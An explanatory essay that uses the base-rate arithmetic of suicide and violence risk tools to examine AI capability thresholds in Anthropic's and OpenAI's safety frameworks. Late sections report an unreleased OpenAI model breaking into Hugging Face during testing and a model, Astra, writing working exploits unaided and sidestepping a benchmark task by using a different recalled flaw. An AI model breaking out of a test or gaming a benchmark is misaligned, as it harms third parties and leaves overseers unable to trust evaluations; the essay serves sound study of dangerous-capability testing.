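# What Suicide and Violence Risk Prediction Teaches About AI Capability Thresholds

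## How psychiatric risk tools and AI capability thresholds work

Psychiatric risk assessment means estimating how likely a patient is to die by suicide, self-harm or be violent, so that clinicians, hospitals and courts can decide what care or restriction the patient needs. In AI capability assessment, a much newer practice, a developer tests a new model for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and uses the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. The two practices developed separately and measure different things, but they follow the same procedure. Someone assesses the patient or model, turns the findings into a score or judgement, compares that with a cut-off, assigns a tier and acts on the tier.

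The SAD PERSONS scale, which American clinicians published in 1983, is a one-page procedure for judging suicide risk. The clinician gives a patient one point for each of ten characteristics, including depression, a previous attempt, alcohol abuse and an organised plan. The original guidance allowed patients with two points or fewer to go home with follow-up, and recommended admitting those with seven or more, against their will if necessary.

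### Psychiatric risk tools and the decisions they feed

In the oldest method, a clinician interviews the patient, reads the notes and judges the risk without using a tool. Two clinicians can weigh the same history differently, and nobody can check afterwards how either of them weighed it.

A risk tool is any scale, checklist, structured judgement or statistical model that clinicians use to rate a patient's risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. A scale has fixed questions and scoring. Clinicians complete some scales, such as SAD PERSONS, and patients complete others, such as the Beck Hopelessness Scale. A total score can't be read as a probability until researchers have followed up a large number of people with that score and counted how many harmed themselves or others.

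Actuarial instruments link a person's score to an observed rate of later violence. Canadian researchers developed the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) by following men whom a maximum-security psychiatric hospital had assessed or treated, and identifying which facts in their files were associated with later violence. They kept twelve items, including a psychopathy score, age at the time of the offence and problems at primary school, and used the data to set each item's weight. The assessor scores the items but cannot adjust the weights or the total, which places a man in one of nine bands. For each band, the VRAG gives the proportion of men in the original sample who were violent again within a set number of years.

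In structured professional judgement, the clinician makes the final decision. The HCR-20, the best-known instrument of this type for violence, has twenty factors: ten historical, five clinical and five about how the patient will manage in future. The assessor rates whether each factor is present, considers how much it matters for this patient, and then judges the risk to be low, moderate or high, without a numerical cut-off. Researchers often add up the items to study the instrument, but its developers advise clinicians against doing so.

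Machine-learning and other statistical models use health records, often without an interview. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, runs a model on its patients' records every month and refers the highest-scoring 0.1% at each facility to clinicians for review.

The decisions that follow a risk rating vary widely in how seriously they affect the patient. A rating may prompt a phone call after discharge, an earlier appointment or a written safety plan. On a ward, it may determine how often nurses check on someone. It may also contribute to compulsory admission, or to keeping a person in a secure hospital for years after an offence. The harm from a false alarm can therefore range from very little, when it leads to a phone call, to the loss of someone's liberty, when it is used in a detention hearing.

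### Reading accuracy off a table

Suppose a service assesses 1,000 patients with some risk tool, follows them for a year and then counts. The figures below are invented.

| | Came to harm | Did not come to harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, meaning the share of the group in which the outcome occurs, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns. The tool flagged 30 of the 50 patients who came to harm, so its sensitivity is 60%. It left 855 of the other 950 unflagged, so its specificity is 90%.

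A clinician assessing a flagged patient needs to read across the rows instead. Of the 125 flagged patients, 30 came to harm, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 24%, and about three in four flags were false alarms. Of the 875 unflagged patients, 855 stayed safe, a negative predictive value (NPV) of 97.7%. This is only slightly higher than the 95% of the whole group who stayed safe, so a clinician who called everybody low risk would have been right nearly as often. The tool did not flag 20 of the 50 people who came to harm.

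The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that the condition is present. For a flag, it equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, or 0.60 / 0.10 = 6. Before the assessment, the odds of harm were 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag raises them to 6 to 19, which is again a probability of 24%.

Discrimination is how often a tool ranks a random true case above a random non-case. Researchers usually report it as the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC summarizes performance across every possible cut-off, so a clinician cannot use even a good AUC to work out how many of the patients above a particular cut-off will come to harm.

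### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) described the policy's principle as "if-then" commitments, under which the company would adopt stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 mainly addressed the risk that people with modest resources and expertise might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic first activated its safeguards in May 2025. The company deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what such models would be like.

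A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. The cut-off is described in words, unlike the numerical cut-off in SAD PERSONS, and Anthropic has reworded its thresholds repeatedly. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.1 (March 2025) added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split the threshold for AI research and development into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and the other for dramatically speeding up AI progress. By version 3.0, the AI research and development threshold was described as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers,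 and version 3.1 specified the rate of capability improvement. Version 3.3 (May 2026) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic gave three reasons for it: the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements planned for the highest levels. Anthropic explained that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests was also not enough to show that the risk was high.

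The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from the safeguards it recommends that the whole industry adopt at each capability level. Some of the safeguards for the upper tiers are therefore now recommendations. A comparable hospital would keep its risk categories but no longer promise to carry out, on its own, every measure listed for the highest ones. The policy also commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

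Anthropic's page, last updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4 as the version in force, effective from 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The changes covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer can also declare a threshold met on the basis of a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

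### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and the present version in April 2025. It is concerned only with severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each. (The 2023 version also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI dropped them because they played no part in how it worked.)

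| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with only basic technical training to create known threats, well beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack, with almost no human direction |
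| AI self-improvement | Is worth a very capable mid-career research engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop, with the help of tools, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

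Words like "many", "hardened" and "novel" leave room for argument, and OpenAI has a procedure for settling it. Every model covered by the framework first goes through automated tests, for which the company has set "indicative thresholds" in advance. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. Test scores inform the finding but don't determine it, because the group also applies what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. This procedure is much closer to the HCR-20 than to the VRAG, because people examine a fixed list of things and then make a rating. In practice, OpenAI can also conclude that it cannot rule a capability out, as it did for Critical capability in a model called Astra.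 It announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* and tightened its controls on that basis.

A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level must also have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

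None of these tiers includes a probability, whereas each VRAG band comes with a rate of violence in a known group of men. "High" describes what a model can do and the harm that might result. In another report, OpenAI separately judges how likely that harm is once the safeguards are in place.

In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI described the change more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment work and security measures together across training and deployment. Its later actions fit this milder description. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra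 against the same two conditions, and two days later it released the model as its first at the Critical level (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework for this. These announcements add demands on training but leave the High and Critical definitions unchanged. OpenAI (2026) also called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law.

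### What the testers run

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, usually marked automatically, that cost little enough to run on every model. On ExploitBench, for example, a model has to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The weakness is that the answers may be in a model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

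In expert-led assessments, specialists test a model on more realistic tasks. OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could find previously unreported flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chain them into a complete attack. This kind of test is much closer than a benchmark to what the Critical threshold describes, but it requires skilled people and covers only the few targets they choose.

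An uplift trial is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice, which an uplift trial measures directly, while a benchmark tests only the model's knowledge. But uplift trials take a long time. Anthropic supported an extensive trial with real laboratory work and still found the evidence ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

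Capability testing depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with its best supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may find a better technique later.

OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall", which are other names for PPV and sensitivity. Its account of how it measures capabilities gives no figure for either, and such figures would probably be hard to obtain. A hospital can fill in the columns of the table above by waiting a year and counting outcomes. For a capability threshold, the columns would show whether each model already had the ability when it was tested, and the developer would have to establish that by a better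 method than the tests being assessed. It would also need a good number of models both above and below the threshold. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in September 2026, it had never placed any other model there.

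## Working out what a positive result means when the outcome is rare

A test's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that are correct, depends partly on how common the condition is in the group taking the test. The same tool can therefore have a fairly high PPV in one hospital and a very low one in another. This matters a great deal in psychiatry because suicide is rare even among the patients clinicians worry about most.

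### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a share p of a group will come to harm, and a clinician assesses all N members with a tool whose sensitivity is Se and whose specificity is Sp. The tool correctly flags N × p × Se people and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) people. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones cancels N and leaves:

correct flags / wrong flags = [p / (1 − p)] × [Se / (1 − Sp)]

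The left-hand side is the odds that a flagged person will come to harm. The right-hand side is the odds before the assessment times the likelihood ratio (LR). This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. Converting the odds back to a probability gives:

PPV = (p × LR) / (p × LR + 1 − p)

The invented tool in the earlier table had a likelihood ratio of 6 and, at a base rate of 5%, a PPV of 24%. If another clinic uses the same tool where only 0.5% of patients come to harm, a flag raises the odds of harm from 1:199 to 6:199, and the PPV is 2.9%. When the outcome is rare, multiplying the base rate by the likelihood ratio gives a quick estimate of the PPV.

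By the same formula, a flagged person is more likely than not to come to harm only if the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p) / p, where p is the base rate. That threshold is 19 at a base rate of 5%, 199 at 0.5% and 9,999 at 0.01%.

*Suicide Risk Assessment* (Carter and Spittal, 2018) gives two rules of thumb for whether a clinical test is useful. The likelihood ratio should be above 10, and the PPV should be above 80% before a service allocates treatment based on a positive result, though a lower PPV is enough if the treatment is cheap and harmless. One test can easily meet both when the condition is common. At a base rate of 0.5%, however, a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a PPV of only 4.8%, and a PPV of 80% would require a likelihood ratio of about 800.

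All these calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a tool is used on a new group. Carter and Spittal consider this usually true, but it is an approximation.

### Pokorny's nearly perfect test

In the best-known demonstration, *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, Pokorny (1983) followed 4,800 patients admitted consecutively to the psychiatric wards of a Veterans Administration hospital. Staff had rated the patients on a wide range of measures, including most of those earlier research had linked to suicide. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides and suicide attempts. Pokorny then tried to predict individual suicides using single items, combined scores and formulas that weighted several items. Every method missed many of the patients who died by suicide and flagged far too many others to be workable.

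Pokorny also asked how much a better test would help. He imagined one with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far beyond anything available, and applied it to patients with a suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 a year, the rate among inpatients in his unit. For 100,000 such patients, the results would be:

| | Died by suicide | Did not die by suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 495 | 995 | 1,490 |
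| Not flagged | 5 | 98,505 | 98,510 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The PPV is 495 out of 1,490, or 33%. The test wrongly flags only 1% of survivors, but there are 199 survivors for every suicide, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by two to one. Pokorny then tried more realistic figures of 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among the same 100,000 patients, the test would flag 250 correctly and 9,950 wrongly, a PPV of about 2%.

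Rosen had already pointed out in 1954 that because suicide is infrequent, predicting it has the same limits as predicting any other infrequent event. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) considered any psychological test efficient only if it let clinicians make more correct decisions than they could from the base rate alone.

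Pokorny's imaginary test does not meet that standard. A clinician who followed it would make 1,000 errors, with 995 false alarms and five missed suicides, while one who ignored it and called all 100,000 patients low risk would make only 500. The test still has value, because a missed suicide is far worse than an unnecessary appointment, and counting errors treats the two as equal. But the comparison shows how little we learn about a test for something rare from knowing that it is 99% accurate.

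The same arithmetic may help explain why clinicians keep trusting their own predictions. Carter and Spittal describe a clinician who assesses 1,000 people after hospital treatment for self-harm, sends most of them home as low risk and admits the rest. About 17 of the 1,000 will die by suicide within a year, and very few within the next day or two. The clinician will see about 98% of these patients survive the year, regardless of who was admitted, and can easily take this as proof of good judgement.

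### What suicide tools achieve in practice

Pokorny's "realistic" figure of 2% has held up fairly well. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that sorted psychiatric patients, or people who had attempted suicide, into high-risk and lower-risk groups and then followed them. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of the others. High-risk patients were therefore in much more danger, but about 94 or 95 of every 100 did not die by suicide during follow-up, which was far longer than the period most decisions about admission or observation cover.

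Large and colleagues expected newer studies to predict better than older ones but found no sign that they did. The pooled sensitivity was 56% and the specificity 79%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. They also found that combining many risk factors separated patients little better than some individual risk factors do.

*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) examined PPV directly in 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistically derived scales, all of which used a cut-off to label some patients high risk. The pooled PPV for suicide was again 5.5%. For self-harm it was 26.3%, but the usefulness of that figure depends on how many of the patients would have harmed themselves anyway. In the better-conducted studies, the PPV for self-harm was 16.1%. About 16.3% of all patients treated in hospital for self-harm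 repeat it within a year, so clinicians could learn little from a high-risk label in those studies beyond the fact that the patient had been treated for self-harm.

The same review also shows how a high base rate can make a weak test look good. The best single test for suicide measured a breakdown product of serotonin in the spinal fluid, and its PPV was 21.1%. But on average, 17% of the patients in the six studies of this test died by suicide. The studies were small, and most involved inpatients with depression and lasted longer than a year. A positive result therefore raised the probability of suicide only from 17% to about 21%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. About 0.5% of ordinary psychiatric inpatients die by suicide in the year after discharge, and the same result would raise that probability to less than 0.7%.

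The second case is self-harm by psychiatric inpatients, for which the pooled PPV was 27%. The base rate in the pooled studies was 17.9%, so the tools had a likelihood ratio of only 1.68. Elsewhere, about 6.5% of such patients harm themselves in the year after they leave hospital. With that base rate, the same PPV would have meant a likelihood ratio of 5.2, which Carter and colleagues thought might be useful. Readers therefore need the base rate to tell whether a high PPV comes from a good test or from a sample with many cases.

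Better statistical methods have not solved the problem. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, covered 102 models, ranging from clinical judgement to machine learning, and more than 20 million people. The models discriminated fairly well, with a pooled AUC of 0.79, and the odds of suicide were 7.7 times as high in the high-risk groups as in the others. But the pooled PPV was 2.8% in the 36 cohort studies that provided enough data to calculate it, so about 34 of every 35 predictions of suicide were false. The PPV was this low even though researchers had tested the models on the same data they used to fit them, which tends to make models look more accurate than they are.

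The models that Corke and colleagues reviewed separated higher-risk from lower-risk people more strongly than the older tools in Large's review, but had a lower PPV. One likely reason is that their review included samples from primary care and the general population, where suicide is rarer. Machine learning models had the highest odds ratio, 11.6, with an uncertainty range of 6.0 to 22.3, but the difference from other methods was not statistically significant.

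*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 53 machine-learning studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. Depending on the outcome and the study design, the pooled AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 and the likelihood ratio from 6.5 to 9.9, so a flag from one of these models was considerably more informative than one from an older scale. The PPV was still only 6% for suicide, 9% for suicide and self-harm combined, and 16% to 17% for self-harm.

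For self-harm, a higher AUC did not mean a higher PPV. Studies that compared known cases with chosen controls, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy, had a pooled AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.80 for studies that followed whole groups. But the likelihood ratios at the cut-offs used were nearly the same, at 9.2 and 9.4. When Spittal and colleagues applied the same base rate to both, the PPVs were nearly the same too.

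They also calculated what a flag would mean if a model with a given likelihood ratio were used on different groups. The table below shows three of their results for a likelihood ratio of 10. The last column follows from the PPVs.

| Group and outcome | Base rate over one year | PPV | False alarms for each true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| People leaving hospital after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% | About 5 |
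| People leaving hospital after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% | About 0.5 |

The last two rows describe the same kind of patient. The PPV rises from 17% to 66% only because the outcome changes from suicide to self-harm, which is eight times as common in this group. Even the 66% is for self-harm over a full year, and the rate is lower over shorter periods. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, for example, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks, which is closer to the period a discharge team has to plan for. At the four-week rate, a model with a likelihood ratio of 20, about twice the pooled figures, would have a PPV of 30%.

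A model can rank people well and still have a low PPV. In Simon and colleagues' 2018 model of American patients seen in specialist mental-health clinics, one of the 53 models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. The PPV for this group was 0.3%, or about one suicide for every 330 flags. A health service could reasonably be impressed by the 48% and still have no treatment cheap and safe enough to give to all 330 people.

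A low PPV may also understate a tool's accuracy. If clinicians help the patients they flag, some of those patients will survive because of the flag, and researchers will count them as false alarms. Carter and Spittal take this possibility seriously but think the effect is small. They cite a review of clinicians' predictions of repeat self-harm, which includes an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. Even if every patient had completed treatment and it had worked as well as the best evidence allows, the rate of self-harm without treatment would have been only one or two percentage points higher than the observed rate, too little to make the PPV clinically useful. That argument applies to the treatments available now. A hospital with a highly effective treatment would need a different way to judge its tool, because the treatment would prevent the outcomes that the tool predicted.

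### Why violence tools look better

Violence tools have much higher PPVs. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reviewed nine widely used instruments, including the VRAG and the HCR-20, in 73 samples with 24,847 people from 13 countries. In the median sample, 41% of the people whom the violence tools rated at moderate or high risk went on to offend violently. The middle half of the samples had PPVs between 27% and 60%.

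The sensitivity and specificity suggest that violence is no easier to predict than suicide. The violence tools flagged 92% of the people who later offended violently, but they also flagged 64% of those who didn't, so the likelihood ratio was only about 1.4. The median base rate in these samples was 32%. Bayes' rule combines these figures into a PPV of about 40%, almost exactly the 41% that Fazel and colleagues found, so most of that PPV comes from the base rate.

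| Tools and outcome | Likelihood ratio | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning models, suicide (cohort studies) | 9.9 | 0.7% | 6% |
| Machine-learning models, self-harm (cohort studies) | 9.4 | 2.1% | 17% |
| Violence tools, violent offending | About 1.4 | 32% | 41% |

If a suicide tool had the same likelihood ratio as the violence tools, its PPV at a base rate of 0.7% would be about 1%. This comparison slightly understates the violence tools' performance, because the reviewers counted a moderate rating as a flag. When they compared only the high and low groups, the likelihood ratio rose to about 3. That is still well below the suicide models' ratio, and a clinician can't leave out the patients rated moderate.

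Sexual offending fits the same pattern. Its median base rate was lower, at 17%, and the tools designed to predict it had a PPV of 23%.

Later evidence from forensic hospitals, which treat people who have offended or been violent, is patchier. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers 50 studies of patients after they left these hospitals. The pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ran from 0.64 to 0.72. Only nine studies gave the figures needed to judge what a flag means for an individual patient, and their PPVs ranged from 30% to 74%.

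The PPV of 74% at the top of that range reflects how common violent reoffending was in the sample, not an excellent tool. No study in the group had a sensitivity above 80% or a specificity above 85%, so the likelihood ratio was at most about 5.3. For a PPV of 74% at that ratio, at least a third of the people in the sample must have reoffended violently. Ogonah and colleagues put the usual rate of violent reconviction after discharge at about 12% within two years. At that base rate, a likelihood ratio of 5.3 would give a PPV of only 42%.

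A "high risk" label therefore does not correspond to a fixed probability. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* (Singh, Fazel and colleagues, 2014) compiled rates of violence from 57 samples of people whom standard tools had rated high risk. The median annual rate was 12.9%, but half of the samples had rates below 6.5% or above 19%. For the VRAG alone, annual rates ranged from 6.5% to 75%. The base rate explained part of this variation. For each extra percentage point of violence among people not rated high risk, the odds of violence in the high-risk group rose by 7%. Rates also varied with the type of tool and the proportion of men in the sample. Singh and colleagues concluded that nobody should assign a standard probability to a patient's rating without knowing the local base rate, and noted that clinicians had no resource for looking up local base rates.

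### How many people a hospital would have to detain

Researchers sometimes express PPV as the number needed to detain, which is how many people judged to be at risk a hospital or prison would have to hold to prevent one from being violent. If detention prevents all violence, this number is 1 divided by the PPV. Fazel and colleagues reported a median of two people, and the middle half of the samples ranged from two to four.

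The figure of two people detained to prevent one from being violent depends on how long the researchers followed them. In the review as a whole, people were in the community for about four years on average, so a hospital would have to detain its patients for about that long to prevent the violence that the studies counted. Singh and colleagues found a median rate of 12.9% a year among high-risk people. At that rate, a hospital would have to detain about eight of them for a year to prevent one from being violent.

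An earlier review by Buchanan and Leese (2001) put the number at six. Fazel and colleagues noted that the base rates in the two reviews were similar, at 32% and 26%, and pointed to differences in the tools and samples. Those differences can hardly explain the whole gap, because in a group where 26% of people become violent, detaining about four people at random would be enough to prevent one from being violent. Buchanan and Leese's six probably reflects a lower base rate than the median in the studies they reviewed.

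The number also rises when tools are used outside the settings where researchers tested them. Fazel and colleagues expected lower PPVs in general psychiatry, where violence is less common, but cited surveys showing that more than 60% of general psychiatric patients were routinely assessed for violence risk. Even among discharged forensic patients, about 4% reoffend violently each year. At that rate, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 has a PPV of under 6%, and a hospital would have to detain about 18 flagged people for a year to prevent one from offending violently.

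Much of the violence in these studies was also less serious than the kind that leads people to call for detention. Fazel and colleagues counted incidents that never led to a conviction, using clinical records and other sources. This is a sensible way to study violence, since many assaults never reach a court. But it makes the outcome more common, so a hospital that wants to prevent killings has to use the base rate for killings instead.

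Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in 10,000 in some group will kill somebody in the next year. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 10, far better than the violence tools achieved, would have a PPV of 0.1%, and a hospital would have to detain about 1,000 flagged patients for a year to prevent one homicide. With the likelihood ratio of 1.4 from the violence review, it would have to detain about 7,000. Violence tools lose their advantage over suicide tools when the violence they predict is as rare as suicide.

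### The "double whammy" of low prevalence

Improving a weak tool by collecting more data is hard when the outcome is rare, as Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) explain in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*. Researchers need enormous samples to build a better tool, and even then its PPV is likely to be low.

Studying even one risk factor requires a large sample when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 1% of people without the factor come to harm and that the factor doubles the risk. If half of the population has the factor, researchers must follow more than 5,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If only one person in ten has it, they must follow more than 14,000. A prediction model combines many factors, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of harm for each factor examined, so that the model does not pick up chance patterns.

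Suicide researchers have often fallen far short of this. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a study by Krupinski and colleagues that examined 272 risk factors at a single university hospital, using a dataset with 33 suicides. The rule of thumb required 2,720 suicides. At a suicide rate of 0.5% a year, that would mean following 544,000 patients for a year. Linked national databases can cover that many patients, but they tend to record broad demographic and clinical facts, not the weekly changes in symptoms that might show when a patient is in most danger.

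More data cannot remove the other problem, which is the one that Pokorny illustrated. For a base rate p and a sensitivity S, Fanshawe and Fazel give the relative risk (RR) that a tool must achieve to reach a chosen PPV, meaning how many times more likely harm must be among flagged people than among unflagged ones:

RR = (PPV − p × S) / (p × (1 − S))

With a base rate of 1% and a target PPV of 50%, the relative risk must be at least 50, however few of the true cases the tool catches. It must be 99 for the tool to catch half of them and 246 to catch 80%. For comparison, the high-risk patients in Large's review died by suicide at about six times the rate of the others.

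A flag also needs a high likelihood ratio to make a rare outcome likely. Raising a probability from 1% to 10% takes a ratio of 11, slightly more than the best pooled figure for machine learning. Reaching 25% takes 33, and reaching 50% takes 99, the ratio of Pokorny's imaginary test. Fanshawe and Fazel add that likelihood ratios may change with the base rate, but they reach the same conclusion from the relative risk. They expect more complex methods to bring "at best an incremental improvement", though they also argue that a rise from 1% to between 5% and 10% can be worth knowing alongside a clinical assessment.

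Researchers can avoid both problems by predicting something more common, such as self-harm or suicidal thoughts. This requires smaller samples and gives higher PPVs, but the predicted outcome may not be the one clinicians most want to prevent. In a review of 81 studies that Carter and Spittal cite, 1.4% of psychiatric patients with suicidal thoughts died by suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those without. A tool that perfectly identified patients with suicidal thoughts would therefore have a PPV of only 1.4% for suicide within a year.

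## Finding which base rate applies to an AI capability threshold

A strong objection to applying this arithmetic to AI is that a capability evaluation measures what a model can do on the day of the test, while a suicide risk tool forecasts something that very few patients will do, possibly months later. Someone who can read the bottom line of an eye chart has good eyesight, however rare good eyesight may be, and a capability evaluation is closer to that kind of test.

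The objection is right about the test itself, but people also use the results to answer other questions, and each has its own base rate. A reader of a capability rating may want to know whether the model has the ability, whether that ability will lead to a catastrophe, or whether a particular user is trying to misuse it.

### Whether the model has the capability

Some dangerous capabilities are no longer rare among new frontier models. In April 2025, OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in any of the three areas it tracks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card explains that the company treated that product as High in biology in July 2025, without definitive evidence of the capability. The first general-purpose model to get safeguards for High cyber capability followed in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The later ratings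 below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Models | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, o4-mini (April 2025) | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna (July 2026) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol, Luna (September 2026) | High | High | Below High |

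OpenAI rated all six of the 2026 models in the table at least High in biology and cybersecurity, one of them Critical in cybersecurity, and none High in self-improvement. The base rate therefore depends on the threshold. These ratings measure how often OpenAI judged that a model had reached a threshold, which may be more often than models had the ability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of new frontier models have some dangerous ability, and that a test for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 100 models, the test flags 40 of the 50 that have the ability and 5 of the 50 that don't, so its PPV is 40 out of 45, or 89%. The test's likelihood ratio is 8, about the same as for the machine-learning suicide models in the previous section, but their PPV was only 6% because the base rate of suicide is much lower. If only 5% of models had the dangerous ability, the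 PPV of the same test would fall to 30%, so a developer should be warier of a positive result at a capability level that few or no models have reached before.

Testers can avoid this problem by having the model do the actual dangerous task under realistic conditions. A model that cannot write a working exploit will not produce one, so the false-positive rate is practically zero and the base rate hardly matters. OpenAI came close to this with Astra. Its experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build they had given it lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In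 a separate test, Astra broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

If the experts had stopped after 29 hours, they would have had a true positive for an easier target than the one that mattered. A benchmark can mislead in a similar way. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

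The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI had to infer that Astra could exploit many from its successes against a few. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own browser and operating-system tests make its inference reasonable. Astra can clearly write serious exploits unaided, but how widely it can do so is still open to debate.

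Biological capability is harder to test, because nobody can responsibly have a model help a novice make a real weapon. OpenAI uses four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting as proxies, and Astra passed the indicative threshold on three. One of those three was a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63% on it, and reached 90% only when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI does this to avoid mistaking a refusal for ignorance, but it makes false positives more likely. The company calls the High rating in biology precautionary and says that further laboratory studies could change it.

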